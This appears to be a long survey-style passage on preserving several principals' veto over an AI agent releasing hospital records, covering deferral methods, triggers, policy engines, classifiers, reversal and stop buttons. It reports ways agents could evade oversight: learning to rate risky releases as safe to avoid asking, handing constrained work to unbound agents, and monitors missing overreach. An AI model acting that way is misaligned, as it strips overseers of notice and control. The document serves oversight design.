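Learning to defer is the study in machine learning of when a program should hand a decision to an expert, which may be a person or another program. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes the version with several experts as assigning each case to the most suitable one while balancing accuracy against cost. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), Verma and colleagues (2023) were the first to extend a standard training method from one expert to several when the program learns to predict and to defer at the same time.

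Training such a program takes a lot of expert time, because the usual methods need every expert's answer to every example. If four reviewers each spent 15 minutes on each of 1,000 past requests, they would need 1,000 hours in total. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* reduces this by asking only some of the experts about each example.

Later work drops the assumption that experts are always available. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows for experts who work shifts and become less accurate as they tire. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) gives each expert a separate long-run workload limit and estimates their strengths as the work goes on.

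Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add a queue. A language model answers each question with some level of confidence, and the system either returns the answer or sends the question to experts. The best policy is to send it when the chance that the answer is right falls below

1 − *M*/*cₑ*,

where *cₑ* is the cost of a wrong answer and *M* the cost of one more deferral, including the extra congestion it causes. Suppose a wrong answer costs 20. With an empty queue and an *M* of 2, the system asks whenever the model is less than 90% likely to be right. If a backlog raises *M* to 8, it asks only below 60%. Once the queue is full, it cannot ask at all and returns the model's answer.

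Letting an agent act without asking when the review queue is full is reasonable for a question-answering service but would defeat a veto. The hospitals' reviewers can fully review only 32 of the 200 daily requests, so their queue would soon fill up, and the agent would then release records without asking anyone. To preserve the veto, the agent has to stop releasing records when the queue is full.

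Saketos and colleagues also address a lack of feedback. When the system returns the model's answer, nobody checks it, so the system gets no evidence of whether it was right. A few lucky early results can therefore lead the system to classify a type of question as safe and stop collecting the evidence that would correct that mistake. Their algorithm uses a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy, starting from zero, so it asks often at first. The hospitals' agent would need the same caution with the panel, because once it stopped asking, it could not learn that it should have continued.

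The method came close to the best possible policy in theory. Saketos and colleagues also tested it on mathematical and medical questions, where allowing for the queue reduced costs when the experts fell behind and made no difference when they kept up. But their experts, unlike real reviewers, always give the correct answer.

A more basic reason learning to defer suits vetoes badly is that it treats experts as alternative sources of one right answer, so asking the best of them is enough. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) reports that such systems often favour a small group of experts and seldom use the rest. If one hospital's reviewer were the quickest and most accurate, the agent would send her most of its questions, but it could not learn from her answers whether the panel objects. These methods could still help a single principal choose among its own reviewers, who all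 exercise the same veto.

### An agent that decides when to ask

Overman and Bayati's Oversight Game adds learning to the off-switch game and gives both sides a choice at each step. The agent either acts or asks, while the person either trusts it or oversees it. The person can correct or stop an action only if the agent asks and she has chosen to oversee.

In one experiment, Overman and Bayati put lava in the path of an agent that had learned an efficient route across a grid. The agent and a simulated person received the same reward, with penalties of 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. The simulated person knew nothing about the goal and corrected the agent by picking a random safe move. After training, the agent reached the goal without touching lava and asked in about 28% of steps.

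The other experiment used 144 scenarios with office and household software, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. One language model played the agent and another played the person. On scenarios kept out of training, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. That is very selective, but no human took part, and the model playing the person was trained on the same reward as the agent. Each scenario's risky steps were also marked in advance so that training could penalise mistakes there, whereas nobody has a comparable list of the releases that the panel would refuse.

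Overman and Bayati also prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that gains by acting more independently cannot harm the person by doing so. The simplest way to meet these conditions is to give the agent and the person the same reward, but four principals who want different things have no single reward to share. They suggest that the approach could extend to more players but leave this to future work.

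The deeper objection to every method so far is that a principal can refuse only what reaches her, so an agent that decides when to ask controls what she can veto. Training can make this worse. *AI Agents Under EU Law* identifies the risk that reinforcement learning teaches agents to evade oversight. An agent rewarded for finished work and penalized for each question could learn to rate borderline releases as safe. It could also make an honest mistake. In both cases the panel would see a short queue of sensible questions and no sign of what was missing.

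### Triggers that the agent cannot switch off

The principals can instead decide in advance which actions the agent must ask about. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a design in which a written specification lists the actions that always require human review, and the agent may request further reviews when it is unsure. A separate layer of software, called the agent mesh, sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent attempts a listed action, this layer pauses it and shows it to a reviewer, regardless of the agent's own assessment of the risk.

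In a prototype, Luo and Leon-Garcia deliberately showed agents tools they had no permission to use. Over 75 runs, the agents attempted 187 forbidden actions and the software stopped them all, which shows that a rule can hold even when an agent tries to break it. The prototype did not test how reviews would work in practice, because a script approved every one automatically, with no human judgement or delay.

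The hospitals' triggers could include every download, every new recipient and any table with a cell of fewer than ten patients. The software has to check the file's contents directly, since the agent would control any trigger that relied on its description of the file. Each principal should be able to add a trigger alone, and nobody else should be able to remove it. Otherwise three hospitals could agree to stop alerting the panel to small tables.

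Triggers catch only what somebody thought of. A harmless-looking table that identifies patients may match none of them. The agent's judgement can help catch such cases, provided that the agent can add questions but never cancel one. If the triggers select 30 requests a day and reviewing them takes seven and a half hours, a reviewer who works eight hours has time for two more that the agent picks out. In Luo and Leon-Garcia's design, a coordinating program decides whether to pass an agent's question on to a person. The principals would do better to receive these questions directly, so that a second program cannot filter them.

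The triggers also let the principals see which reviews they are giving up. The other 168 requests still go ahead without a full review, but now the principals have chosen which ones, and they can change the list.

### Announcing an action before taking it

MPAC, the protocol that Qian and colleagues designed for agents with different owners, requires a notice before each action instead of leaving the agent to judge when one is needed. Every principal has its own agent, and a coordinating program passes messages between them. In its stricter form, the protocol works as follows:

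1. An agent announces an intent, which states what it plans to do, which resources it will touch and when the plan expires.
2. The coordinator compares this with the other agents' plans and reports any conflict, such as two agents planning to change the same file.
3. The agents involved accept the report or dispute it.
4. If they cannot settle a dispute, they can escalate it to an arbiter whom the session's rules have named in advance.
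5. If nobody resolves it within a set time, the coordinator freezes the disputed resources and rejects further changes to them. Work elsewhere continues.

In one test, an agent planned to fix a security fault in two files while another planned to reorganise the same two files and a third. The coordinator found the overlap before either had changed anything, and the second agent agreed to wait.

An announcement can protect a veto only if the session uses pre-commit mode, in which an agent proposes a change and carries it out only after the coordinator authorises it. In post-commit mode, the agent makes the change and then reports it, so the commit point has passed before anyone can object. Qian and colleagues recommend pre-commit mode for work between organisations. The mode is fixed at the start of a session, so if the hospitals wanted to use post-commit mode, which is faster, for routine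 work in the secure environment, they would need a separate session for downloads.

Some of MPAC's other rules would need changing before it could protect a veto. An arbiter's decision is binding, so a hospital could appeal the panel's refusal and win. The protocol can also force a long-running conflict closed, and the hospitals would have to ensure that this never released the records. A freeze blocks changes to a resource but not copying, so it would have to be extended to cover downloads. The coordinator finds conflicts by comparing the resources that agents declare, so it may miss an agent that leaves a table off its list. This is another reason to check the file itself.

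Qian and colleagues timed three agents reviewing connected parts of a software change, once taking turns in what the study calls a human-mediated process and once working in parallel under MPAC.

| | Taking turns | MPAC |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 131.8 seconds | 27.4 seconds |
| Time the agents spent deciding, added together | 63.1 seconds | 57.1 seconds |
| Time they spent waiting or redoing work, added together | 68.7 seconds | 3.0 seconds |

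The job took about a fifth of the time, and almost none of the saving came from shorter decisions. Some of the time was saved because the agents worked in parallel. If they had taken turns under MPAC, their 60 seconds of deciding and waiting would have made the job take about twice as long. The result comes from one run of one task, and Qian and colleagues warn against generalising from it.

The benchmark also leaves out human decisions, which matter most to a principal with a veto. The agents settled their differences under MPAC without asking a person, and one answer from the panel would have added about 7,200 seconds. Announcing intents can remove delays between agents, but it doesn't reduce the time people need.

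### Pausing only what depends on the answer

While the agent waits for an answer, it can still do work that doesn't depend on that answer. To pause only the steps that depend on a held action, the software needs a record of which outputs each step uses. It then suspends every step that relies on the held action, directly or through other steps. If the panel refuses the action, the software cancels the suspended steps.

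Suppose the answer takes *w* hours, the dependent steps take *D* and the independent ones *I*. An agent that stops everything finishes after *w* + *I* + *D* hours. One that pauses selectively finishes after

max(*w*, *I*) + *D*

hours, which saves whichever of *w* and *I* is shorter. With a two-hour wait, an hour and a half of independent work and one hour of dependent work, the job takes three hours instead of four and a half. If the independent work lasts longer than the wait, the question adds no time at all. An agent with 199 other requests to prepare is nearly always in that position, although the researcher whose release is on hold still has to wait.

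Following these links does not catch every step that the software should stop. Another agent might fetch the same records by a different route, which looks independent because it uses nothing from the held action. Freezing the records, as MPAC does with disputed resources, stops that fetch too. Some steps must also take effect together or not at all, so if one is on hold, the whole group has to wait.

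Selective pausing also makes an agent that follows the waiting-cost formula more willing to ask. At a waiting cost of 3 per hour, a two-hour wait came to 6, more than the 5 the answer was worth, so the agent released the records without asking. If only 40% of that cost comes from work that depends on the release, pausing only that work reduces the total to 2.4, and the agent asks the panel again.

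## Refusals set in advance and software that refuses for you

Selective pausing makes a question less disruptive, but someone still has to answer it, and each reviewer can fully review only 32 of the 200 daily requests. A principal can save some review time by deciding whole classes of requests in advance. A standing refusal is a refusal written once as a rule that software applies to every matching action.

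### How standing refusals combine

A program called a policy engine sits between the agent and the records. Whenever the agent tries to release something, the engine compares the release with every rule on file and blocks it if any rule matches. The comparison takes a fraction of a second and needs no human, so the veto works even when the veto window is close to zero. A standing refusal stops an action, unlike the triggers described earlier, which only pause it until a person answers.

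Each of the four principals might begin with one rule.

| Principal | Standing refusal | What the engine tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | No downloads by companies | Type of recipient and form of release |
| Hospital B | No psychiatric notes | Source of each data field |
| Hospital C | No researchers without current privacy training | Expiry date of the certificate |
| Panel | No tables that single out small groups | Whether any cell counts fewer than ten patients |

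Suppose a university researcher with a valid certificate asks to download a diabetes table whose smallest cell represents seven patients. None of the hospitals' rules match the request, but the panel's rule does, so the engine blocks the download.

*Authenticated Workflows* (2026), which describes a security system for agents, states the rule in terms of sets. If principal *i* permits the actions in *Rᵢ* and refuses those in *Dᵢ*, the combined policy is

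*R* = *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ *R*₃ ∩ *R*₄ and *D* = *D*₁ ∪ *D*₂ ∪ *D*₃ ∪ *D*₄.

The agent may do only what all four principals permit, and none of them can override another's refusal. Adding a fifth principal can shrink the set of permitted actions but never enlarge it.

If the four rules block 10, 6, 4 and 20 requests a day without overlap, 160 of the 200 remain. This cuts each reviewer's reading by ten hours, but the remaining requests would still take her 40 hours.

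Rules can also block every way of completing a task. *SARC* sends these cases to people and forbids a language model to resolve them while the system is running, because nobody could audit the trade-off it made. It also warns of "constraint laundering", in which an agent bound by a rule hands the work to another agent that is not. The engine should therefore restrict access to the records themselves, whichever agent asks for them.

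### Turning a wish into a test

The panel wants to prevent anyone from identifying a patient, but the engine can only check whether a cell counts fewer than ten patients. *SARC* describes a similar translation from a goal to a checkable rule for a company's purchasing agent. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight, which the company interprets as a rule that any order of €50,000 or more waits up to ten minutes for a manager to respond and fails if none does. Neither figure is in the law, so lawyers, engineers and people who know the business have to agree on them. For a firm prohibition, *SARC* favors a test that blocks too much over one that blocks too little.

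The panel's test would miss the earlier pair of tables on a rare disease, which identify a patient only when combined. They count 12 and 11 patients, so the engine would pass both.

A rule can also fail because it matches only certain wording. According to Anthropic's configuration guide for Claude Code, a rule for commands beginning "git push", which sends code to a shared store, misses the same command when an option is inserted between the two words. A rule based on meaning avoids this but needs a classifier, which also makes mistakes. Yan tested a classifier that sorted software tools by what they could do. Under a simulated "never" rule, it failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% of those it should have allowed.

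Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found written policies in 14 of 21 production agent systems. But many are plain-language instructions that the agent itself interprets, which the paper compares to asking the agent to promise to behave. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, instructions likewise shape what the model attempts, and only permission rules determine what the software allows. A standing refusal therefore has to be a rule that the software enforces. Generating these rules automatically is also difficult, since one system that Wang, Li and Tian cite found only 71% of the rules it should have.

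### The case for oversight in advance

Neither approving every action nor checking overall patterns works well for a busy agent, so Baum and colleagues argue on philosophical grounds for "anticipatory" oversight, in which a principal writes a normative agenda before the agent starts. The agenda sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh and the conditions under which it must stop and ask. Afterwards the principal inspects what happened and revises the agenda.

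In one example, a research leader's mail agent declines meetings on her behalf. Each refusal is sensible on its own, but over a week most of the people it turns away are students, whose requests tend to come at short notice. She had never written down that students matter more to her than journalists, and she realizes she believes it only when she sees the pattern. She can then add it to the agenda.

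The example also shows the main weakness of rules, which is that people discover what they left out after something has gone wrong. Baum and colleagues accept this and argue that no complete list is possible, because the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another. The ten-patient rule protects people from a prying advertiser, but it would also stop a hospital from tracing seven patients with a faulty heart valve, a request the panel would surely have approved if asked.

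They also hold the principal answerable for harm within her role even if she could not have foreseen it, since she had the chance to take precautions. Being answerable means owing the people affected an explanation, which may show that she did nothing wrong. Luck still matters, because even a carefully written agenda may not cover the cases that arise. The documents can also create an illusion of control if nobody reads the logs or changes the rules.

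The account covers only deployments with a single principal. Its treatment of refusals extends easily to several principals, because refusals written separately can be pooled, but purposes cannot be pooled in the same way. If the hospitals want more research and the panel wants less exposure, the agent cannot determine which releases to propose by combining their agendas.

### When people write their own rules

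Yan's August 2026 experiment tested whether rules written in advance protect people better than prompts. One group ruled on all 18 actions of a simulated day. In the second group, a model let eight actions through and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the user's request. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

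| Design | Participants | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when the person was asked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides every action | 34 | 60% | 40% | 18 |
| Model screens first | 44 | 54% | 46% | 10 |
| Person writes four rules | 35 | 40% | 67% | 10.9 |

After adjustment, the rule-writers blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who decided every action, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 32. The gap between the rule-writers and the model-screened group was 14.5 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time once the time spent writing the rules was included.

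The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Together they faced 245 overreaching actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these and "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 triggered prompts, and the participants approved 133 of them. Those 133 made up most of the 148 overreaching actions that ran.

The refusals worked wherever people had written them, though they also blocked 11 actions that the task required. But people seldom wrote them. A "never" rule for private information would have stopped every overreaching action in that category without blocking anything useful, yet only 10 of the 35 people chose it. They could not know this in advance, and keeping the choice open may have seemed prudent. However, in 56 cases a person was prompted to approve an action that they had said before the task the assistant should never do, and in 24 of them the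 person approved it.

The study does not show why rule-writers approved more. They saw prompts only for actions they had marked "ask", so their approval rate is not directly comparable with the other group's. Nineteen of the 35 were also recruited in a later round that assigned everyone to rule-writing, although excluding them gives a similar result. The four categories were broad, and the decisions had no real consequences.

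For the hospitals, "ask" returns the request to a reviewer who is already short of time, so it is not a refusal. Yan suggests showing people examples of what a rule would send back to them before they choose it. The panel could similarly run a draft rule over last month's requests, see which ones it would have blocked, and add an exception for cases like the heart valves.

### How auto mode decides

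Some refusals need more judgement than a fixed test allows. A software representative is a program that reviews actions and refuses them on behalf of one principal. The best-documented program of a similar kind is Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's documentation gives the order of decisions, which, leaving aside some exceptions, is as follows:

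1. The user's fixed rules apply first. A deny rule blocks the action and an ask rule prompts the user.
2. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder go ahead.
3. The classifier judges everything else. If it returns no verdict, the software denies the action.
4. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent may look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to asking the user.

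The classifier's hard denials apply whatever the user wants. A listed exception, or a user message requesting that exact action, overrides a soft denial. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decisions. A representative for the panel should work the same way, because an agent might learn to write reassuring summaries.

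Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the planted commands, far more than the human testers did, and its rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a safety company, attack it with synthetic examples, and after improvements the classifier missed 7% of them. Anthropic reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as authorising the action. That mistake is serious for a veto because it turns consent to one release into consent to another. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

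### One classifier for four principals

Auto mode serves one user or one organisation, and three of its features would undo the panel's veto if the four principals shared it.

A single classifier applies a single standard. Suppose it estimates the chance that a release identifies a patient, and the hospitals would accept up to 5% but the panel only 1%. With the limit at 3%, a release at 2% goes out although the panel would refuse it. Setting the limit at 1% would solve this disagreement, but the principals also object to different things, such as commercial use, and no common scale measures them all.

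Who may edit the settings matters as much. According to Anthropic's guide, individual developers can add entries to the organisation's lists but cannot remove any. Since exceptions override soft denials, a developer's exception can cancel the organisation's soft denial, and the guide calls the combination "not a hard policy boundary". If the panel's refusal were a soft denial, a hospital employee could lift it by adding an exception or by asking for that release. The only refusal a developer cannot lift is a deny rule in the centrally managed settings, and whoever manages those settings could still change it, so the panel needs its own list that nobody else can edit.

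After three blocks in a row, the software returns to manual approval by the person running the session. In the hospital case, that person might work for Hospital A and could then approve what the panel's rule had just stopped. The software should instead send repeated refusals to the principal who set the refusal, and keep the release blocked in the meantime.

### Four representatives and their shared mistakes

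Each principal could instead have its own software representative, with separate instructions, and any of the four representatives could block a release. It is uncertain how well software can imitate a particular principal. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes an assistant that learns from a user's past decisions and those of similar users. The assistant predicted people's data-sharing choices with 85.1% accuracy overall and 94.4% accuracy for its high-confidence predictions.

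Accuracy, however, is a poor measure of software that refuses on the panel's behalf. If the panel objects to 5% of releases, a program that approves everything is right 95% of the time. The panel should measure what share of its own refusals the software reproduces.

Four representatives may also make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding for example whether one follows from the other, and compared the answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, where independent judges would have been wrong together on fewer than one item in the thousand. Kohli converts the average correlation between the models' errors, *φ*, into an equivalent number of independent judges,

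*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

With *k* = 9 and *φ* = 0.391, nine judges are worth about 2.2. Four would be worth 1.8.

The same correlation shows what happens when a release goes out only if every representative misses the harm. Suppose each misses a share *q* of harmful releases. Two of them both miss

*q*² + *φq*(1 − *q*).

If *q* is 11%, this comes to 5.0%, compared with 1.2% for independent representatives. Four representatives will do at least as well as two, but possibly not much better.

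Buying from different suppliers reduces shared errors less than one might hope. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Shared errors remained when the researchers varied the model family or the prompt style.

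These studies used questions with one accepted answer, so they apply to dangers that all four principals would want to catch, such as a table that identifies patients. They do not show how representatives with different instructions would behave where the principals disagree, but in those cases the panel depends on its own representative anyway. For the shared dangers, adding a check that uses a different method would probably help more than adding another language model. For example, one representative could read the request while another program tries to identify patients from the file itself.

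### Who controls a representative

If the hospitals provide the program that represents the panel, they can weaken the panel's veto by changing the program's instructions or replacing its model. The panel should therefore choose the program, write its instructions and have sole control over its settings.

The panel also needs to know what the program does in its name. On *Habermolt* (2026), a platform where personal AI agents deliberate for their users, an agent can decide which discussions to join, and its user may be unaware of most of them. That may be acceptable for exchanging opinions, but a panel in that position would lose notice, the first thing an effective veto needs. A daily list of what its representative passed and refused would restore some of that notice, although the panel would learn of passed releases only after the fact.

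Software is at least quick to test. Reviewing 100 planted harmful requests would take a person 25 hours but a program only minutes. If the program caught them all, the panel could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 3% of requests like those.

The panel must also be able to dismiss its representative. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on software that acts inside people's online accounts, argues that a user should be able to end a program's authority without closing the account, and that doing so should cancel the program's credentials and stop any pending actions. Likewise, the panel should be able to switch off its representative without leaving the shared agent. Until the panel appoints another, its silence should count as refusal. Otherwise, dismissing the representative would let actions proceed without the panel's consent.

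### When old consent should expire

Standing rules can also grant permission. For example, the panel might allow all summary tables from one trusted university to reduce its reviewer's workload. Outdated permissions are riskier than outdated refusals because they can release records without anyone noticing, whereas somebody will complain if a refusal blocks their research. Permissions should therefore expire by default, and refusals should stay until their owner withdraws them. Refusals still need checking, since one that names a data field stops working when somebody renames the field. *SARC* recommends giving every rule an owner, an effective date and a history of changes.

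Drift's signatures, which never lapsed, were an extreme case of a general problem. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) found that, in eight production agents, a user's consent can remain in force after the circumstances that justified it have changed. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep a memory, reports many ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to withdraw them as they age. People also write broad permissions. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands, and many of these permissions allowed practically anything. Claude Code's auto mode does not apply the broadest ones.

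An expiry date solves only part of this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a permission may outlast the task it was granted for, and that a call that was proper as the first step of a job may be improper as the fiftieth. But when people are asked too often, they tire and grant broad permissions that they never revisit. If the panel had 20 standing permissions and spent 15 minutes on each, renewing them weekly would take five of its reviewer's 40 hours each week, while renewing them quarterly would take five hours every three months.

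It is better to tie renewal to events as well as dates. *Anumati* (2026), a proposal for recording consent between agents, requires fresh consent when the policy or the agent's capabilities change, or when the agent starts acting for a different person. If the hospitals gave their agent a new model that could link records across datasets, the panel's permission for summary tables would lapse, because it had agreed to something less risky.

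Software can enforce this with a version number. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), every authorisation carries the number that was current when the system issued it, and the number goes up whenever the agent's effective authority changes. If the panel's permission carries the number 7 and the new model raises the number to 8, the engine rejects any release still carrying a 7, even one already queued, and the agent has to apply again. Changes that don't affect the agent's authority don't raise the number, so the reviewer doesn't have to renew permission needlessly.

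The engine has to compare the numbers at the moment of release. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when someone withdraws consent partway through a job, the withdrawal may not reach every agent working on it. A final check at the records catches those agents unless they have already sent the file.

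## Refusing after the action: reversal, compensation and stop orders

The protections described so far apply before the agent acts. Another approach lets the agent start at once but keeps its work in a form that the principals can undo. This moves the commit point later, so the veto window stays open while the researcher is working. The approach protects a veto only if somebody can undo the action in practice.

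### Working before the window closes

Provisional execution means carrying out an action in a form that the principals can still fully withdraw. In the hospital case, the agent could give a researcher immediate access to the secure environment but hold her download until the delay window closes. That window was 72 hours with the slow panel of patients. If her analysis takes 60 hours, she can finish it during the window and download her file after 72 hours instead of 132. If the panel refuses 5% of requests, the lost work averages at most three hours per request, far less than the 60 hours saved.

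However, the researcher may have spent two days reading patients' records by the time the panel refuses, so the panel can fully prevent only the download. In a stricter version, she would write her analysis using synthetic data, the agent would run it on the real records, and the software would seal the results until the window closed. If the panel refused, the software would delete the results before anyone had seen them. This would slow research, because she could not look at the odd cases in the real data.

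Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built a general system of this kind for language-model agents. When an agent changes a file, the software applies the change to a copy that only the agent sees. When the agent tries to send a message, the software holds it in an outbox. The software then checks the whole task and either applies the changes to the real files and sends the messages, or discards everything. Checking the whole task catches harm that no single step reveals. For example, an agent might read a log that contains a secret key, summarise the log, and post the summary to a team channel.

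In 45 test workflows that each contained a risk, an unprotected agent did the harm every time. Stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14 of the harms before they happened, and Cordon stopped all 45. But Chen and colleagues built the workflows around the kinds of risk Cordon tracks, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how it would handle risks that nobody foresaw. Once a message has left the outbox, Cordon can only keep a record for auditors or compensation.

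The hospitals could hold every download in such an outbox. The agent must not be able to empty it, so the separate program that counts the principals' answers should control it.

### Snapshots and sagas

The simplest way to undo a change is to save a snapshot (a copy of the data at one moment) beforehand and roll back to it. The file system that Zhong and colleagues built takes a snapshot after each of an agent's commands and shows the agent what the command changed. In eight of 11 tasks with a hidden destructive side effect, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the agent thought the damage was part of the job, but the user could still reject it because the system had not yet made it final.

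A snapshot covers only the data that one system stores. For work that spans several systems, engineers use sagas. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) introduced the method for database transactions that ran so long they held up other transactions. A saga splits the work into steps that take effect one at a time, each with a compensating step. If the saga cannot finish, the software runs the compensating steps for the steps it has already completed. Two-phase commit, by contrast, makes every participant wait until all are prepared.

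A release into the secure environment might have three steps:

| Step | Action | Compensating step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Charge the researcher €500 | Refund €500 |
| 2 | Copy the records into her workspace | Delete the copy |
| 3 | Open her account | Close her account |

If the panel refuses after step 3, the software works backwards, closing the account, deleting the copy and then refunding the money. Closing the account first stops her from reading the records while the deletion runs. If the panel refuses after step 2, the software starts with the deletion. A download would be a fourth step with no compensating step, so it has to come last, after the window has closed.

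Compensating steps can fail too. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a guide for software designers, therefore recommends steps that the software can safely repeat. Closing an account twice does no harm, but refunding twice costs €500, so the software should check whether the first refund went through before trying again. The guide also warns that compensation may not restore the starting state, and that designers have to write it separately for each application.

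*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) adapts the idea to agents that choose their steps as they go. It logs each action and, if the task fails, undoes the actions in reverse order, using pairs of actions and compensating steps that developers declared in advance. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM instead relies on compensating steps that a language model generates while planning the work. Declared pairs suit a veto better, because the panel can inspect them before any records move.

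*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system, is based on the argument that people often find it easier to judge a result than to approve a plan. It combines an undo function with limits on the damage from actions that can't be undone, such as letting an agent read email but not send it. The panel could likewise review the finished table instead of a description of it, and cap provisional work at 500 patients' records. As in MPAC's post-commit mode, the review comes after the action, so this approach preserves a veto only where the action can be completely undone.

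### How often people can undo an agent's actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 actions that agents took through Anthropic's models. Claude judged 0.8% of them irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It saw each action in isolation, and almost half of the actions were in software engineering. If each action independently has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a job of 100 actions has a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action.

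The picture is much worse among actions that have gone wrong. Of the 290 public reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected, 207 described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Where the reports showed whether the user could recover, the results were:

| Recovery | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Easy | 31% |
| Possible with substantial effort | 29% |
| Partial loss | 17% |
| Total loss | 23% |

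People are more likely to report a disaster than a mistake they fixed in a minute, so these figures probably overstate how often an ordinary error is permanent. In 68% of the cases where the reports described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, which is a reason not to rely on it to start the reversal.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Somebody must have recorded that state in full, the principal must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. A download fails the third condition no matter how good the hospital's backups are.

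They also classified 536 software tools that agents use. Of the 203 that change anything, they labelled 31 as exactly restorable and 115 as irreversible. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI help, only half of the new ratings matched the draft labels, and nearly all the others were more severe. The principals should therefore test a reversal before they rely on it.

Few designs offer any reversal to test. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed.

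### Paying for what nobody can undo

Compensation can come close to reversal when the loss is money. A hospital that charges a researcher by mistake can refund her with interest. But payment can't make a stranger forget a diagnosis, recover a deleted file that had no backup, or undo an injury from a wrong dose, though it may still be fair to pay the patients affected.

Compensation can also let principals override a veto by paying for the harm. In the earlier example, a release is worth 15 to the hospitals together and −8 to the panel. If the hospitals may ignore the refusal and pay afterwards, they will pay 8 and keep 7. The panel would also depend on whoever assesses the harm. Compensation should therefore cover accidents, and the hospitals should not be able to choose it instead of obeying a refusal.

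Designers can decide in advance which actions must wait. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions before the agent starts, and treats an action as irreversible if compensation is impossible or prohibitively expensive. A cost that is trivial for one principal, such as a hospital, may be prohibitive for another, such as a volunteer panel, so any principal should be able to add an action to the list of those that must wait for the window to close.

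### When others build on the result

Later work can make a refusal more costly, and it can also make reversal impossible. Suppose other people and systems use a set of records five times an hour, and each use has an independent 95% chance of being reversible. After two hours, the chance that all ten uses can be reversed is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. After ten hours it is 8%, and after 24 hours 0.2%. The slowest principal therefore benefits least from a right to reverse, unless the software also keeps later work provisional.

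One principal's reversal can also damage another's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when a person edits a file after an agent has changed it. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the person's work in all eight tests. A more selective method kept the person's work when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file unchanged for somebody to resolve when both had changed the same line. In another test, a standard undo command removed a colleague's later change from a shared project and left the agent's change in place.

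Suppose, in the hospital case, that the agent links records from all three hospitals, and Hospital B then corrects 300 wrong dates in the linked file. If the panel refuses the release and the software restores yesterday's copy, Hospital B loses its corrections. Each principal should instead be able to withdraw its own records without changing the rest.

Even withdrawing records can hurt someone. Hospital C may be halfway through a drug-safety study that needs them. The panel is entitled to refuse the use of the records, but the hospitals can limit the damage by not basing treatment on provisional results.

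### Stopping the whole agent

If the agent itself is faulty, reversing one release at a time is too slow, and somebody has to stop the agent. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that providing a stop button is the easy part, and that the law must also establish who may press it, what evidence justifies pressing it, and whose knowledge counts.

A stop button can go unused even when anyone could press it. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. When four principals can each stop an agent, each may similarly leave it to the others.

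Perez had two language models from different laboratories code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, the obstacle was usually a lack of technical means for physical and agentic systems, and a lack of legal authority for harms such as fraud and deepfakes. The incidents come from a database of harms, so they exclude systems that somebody stopped before they caused harm.

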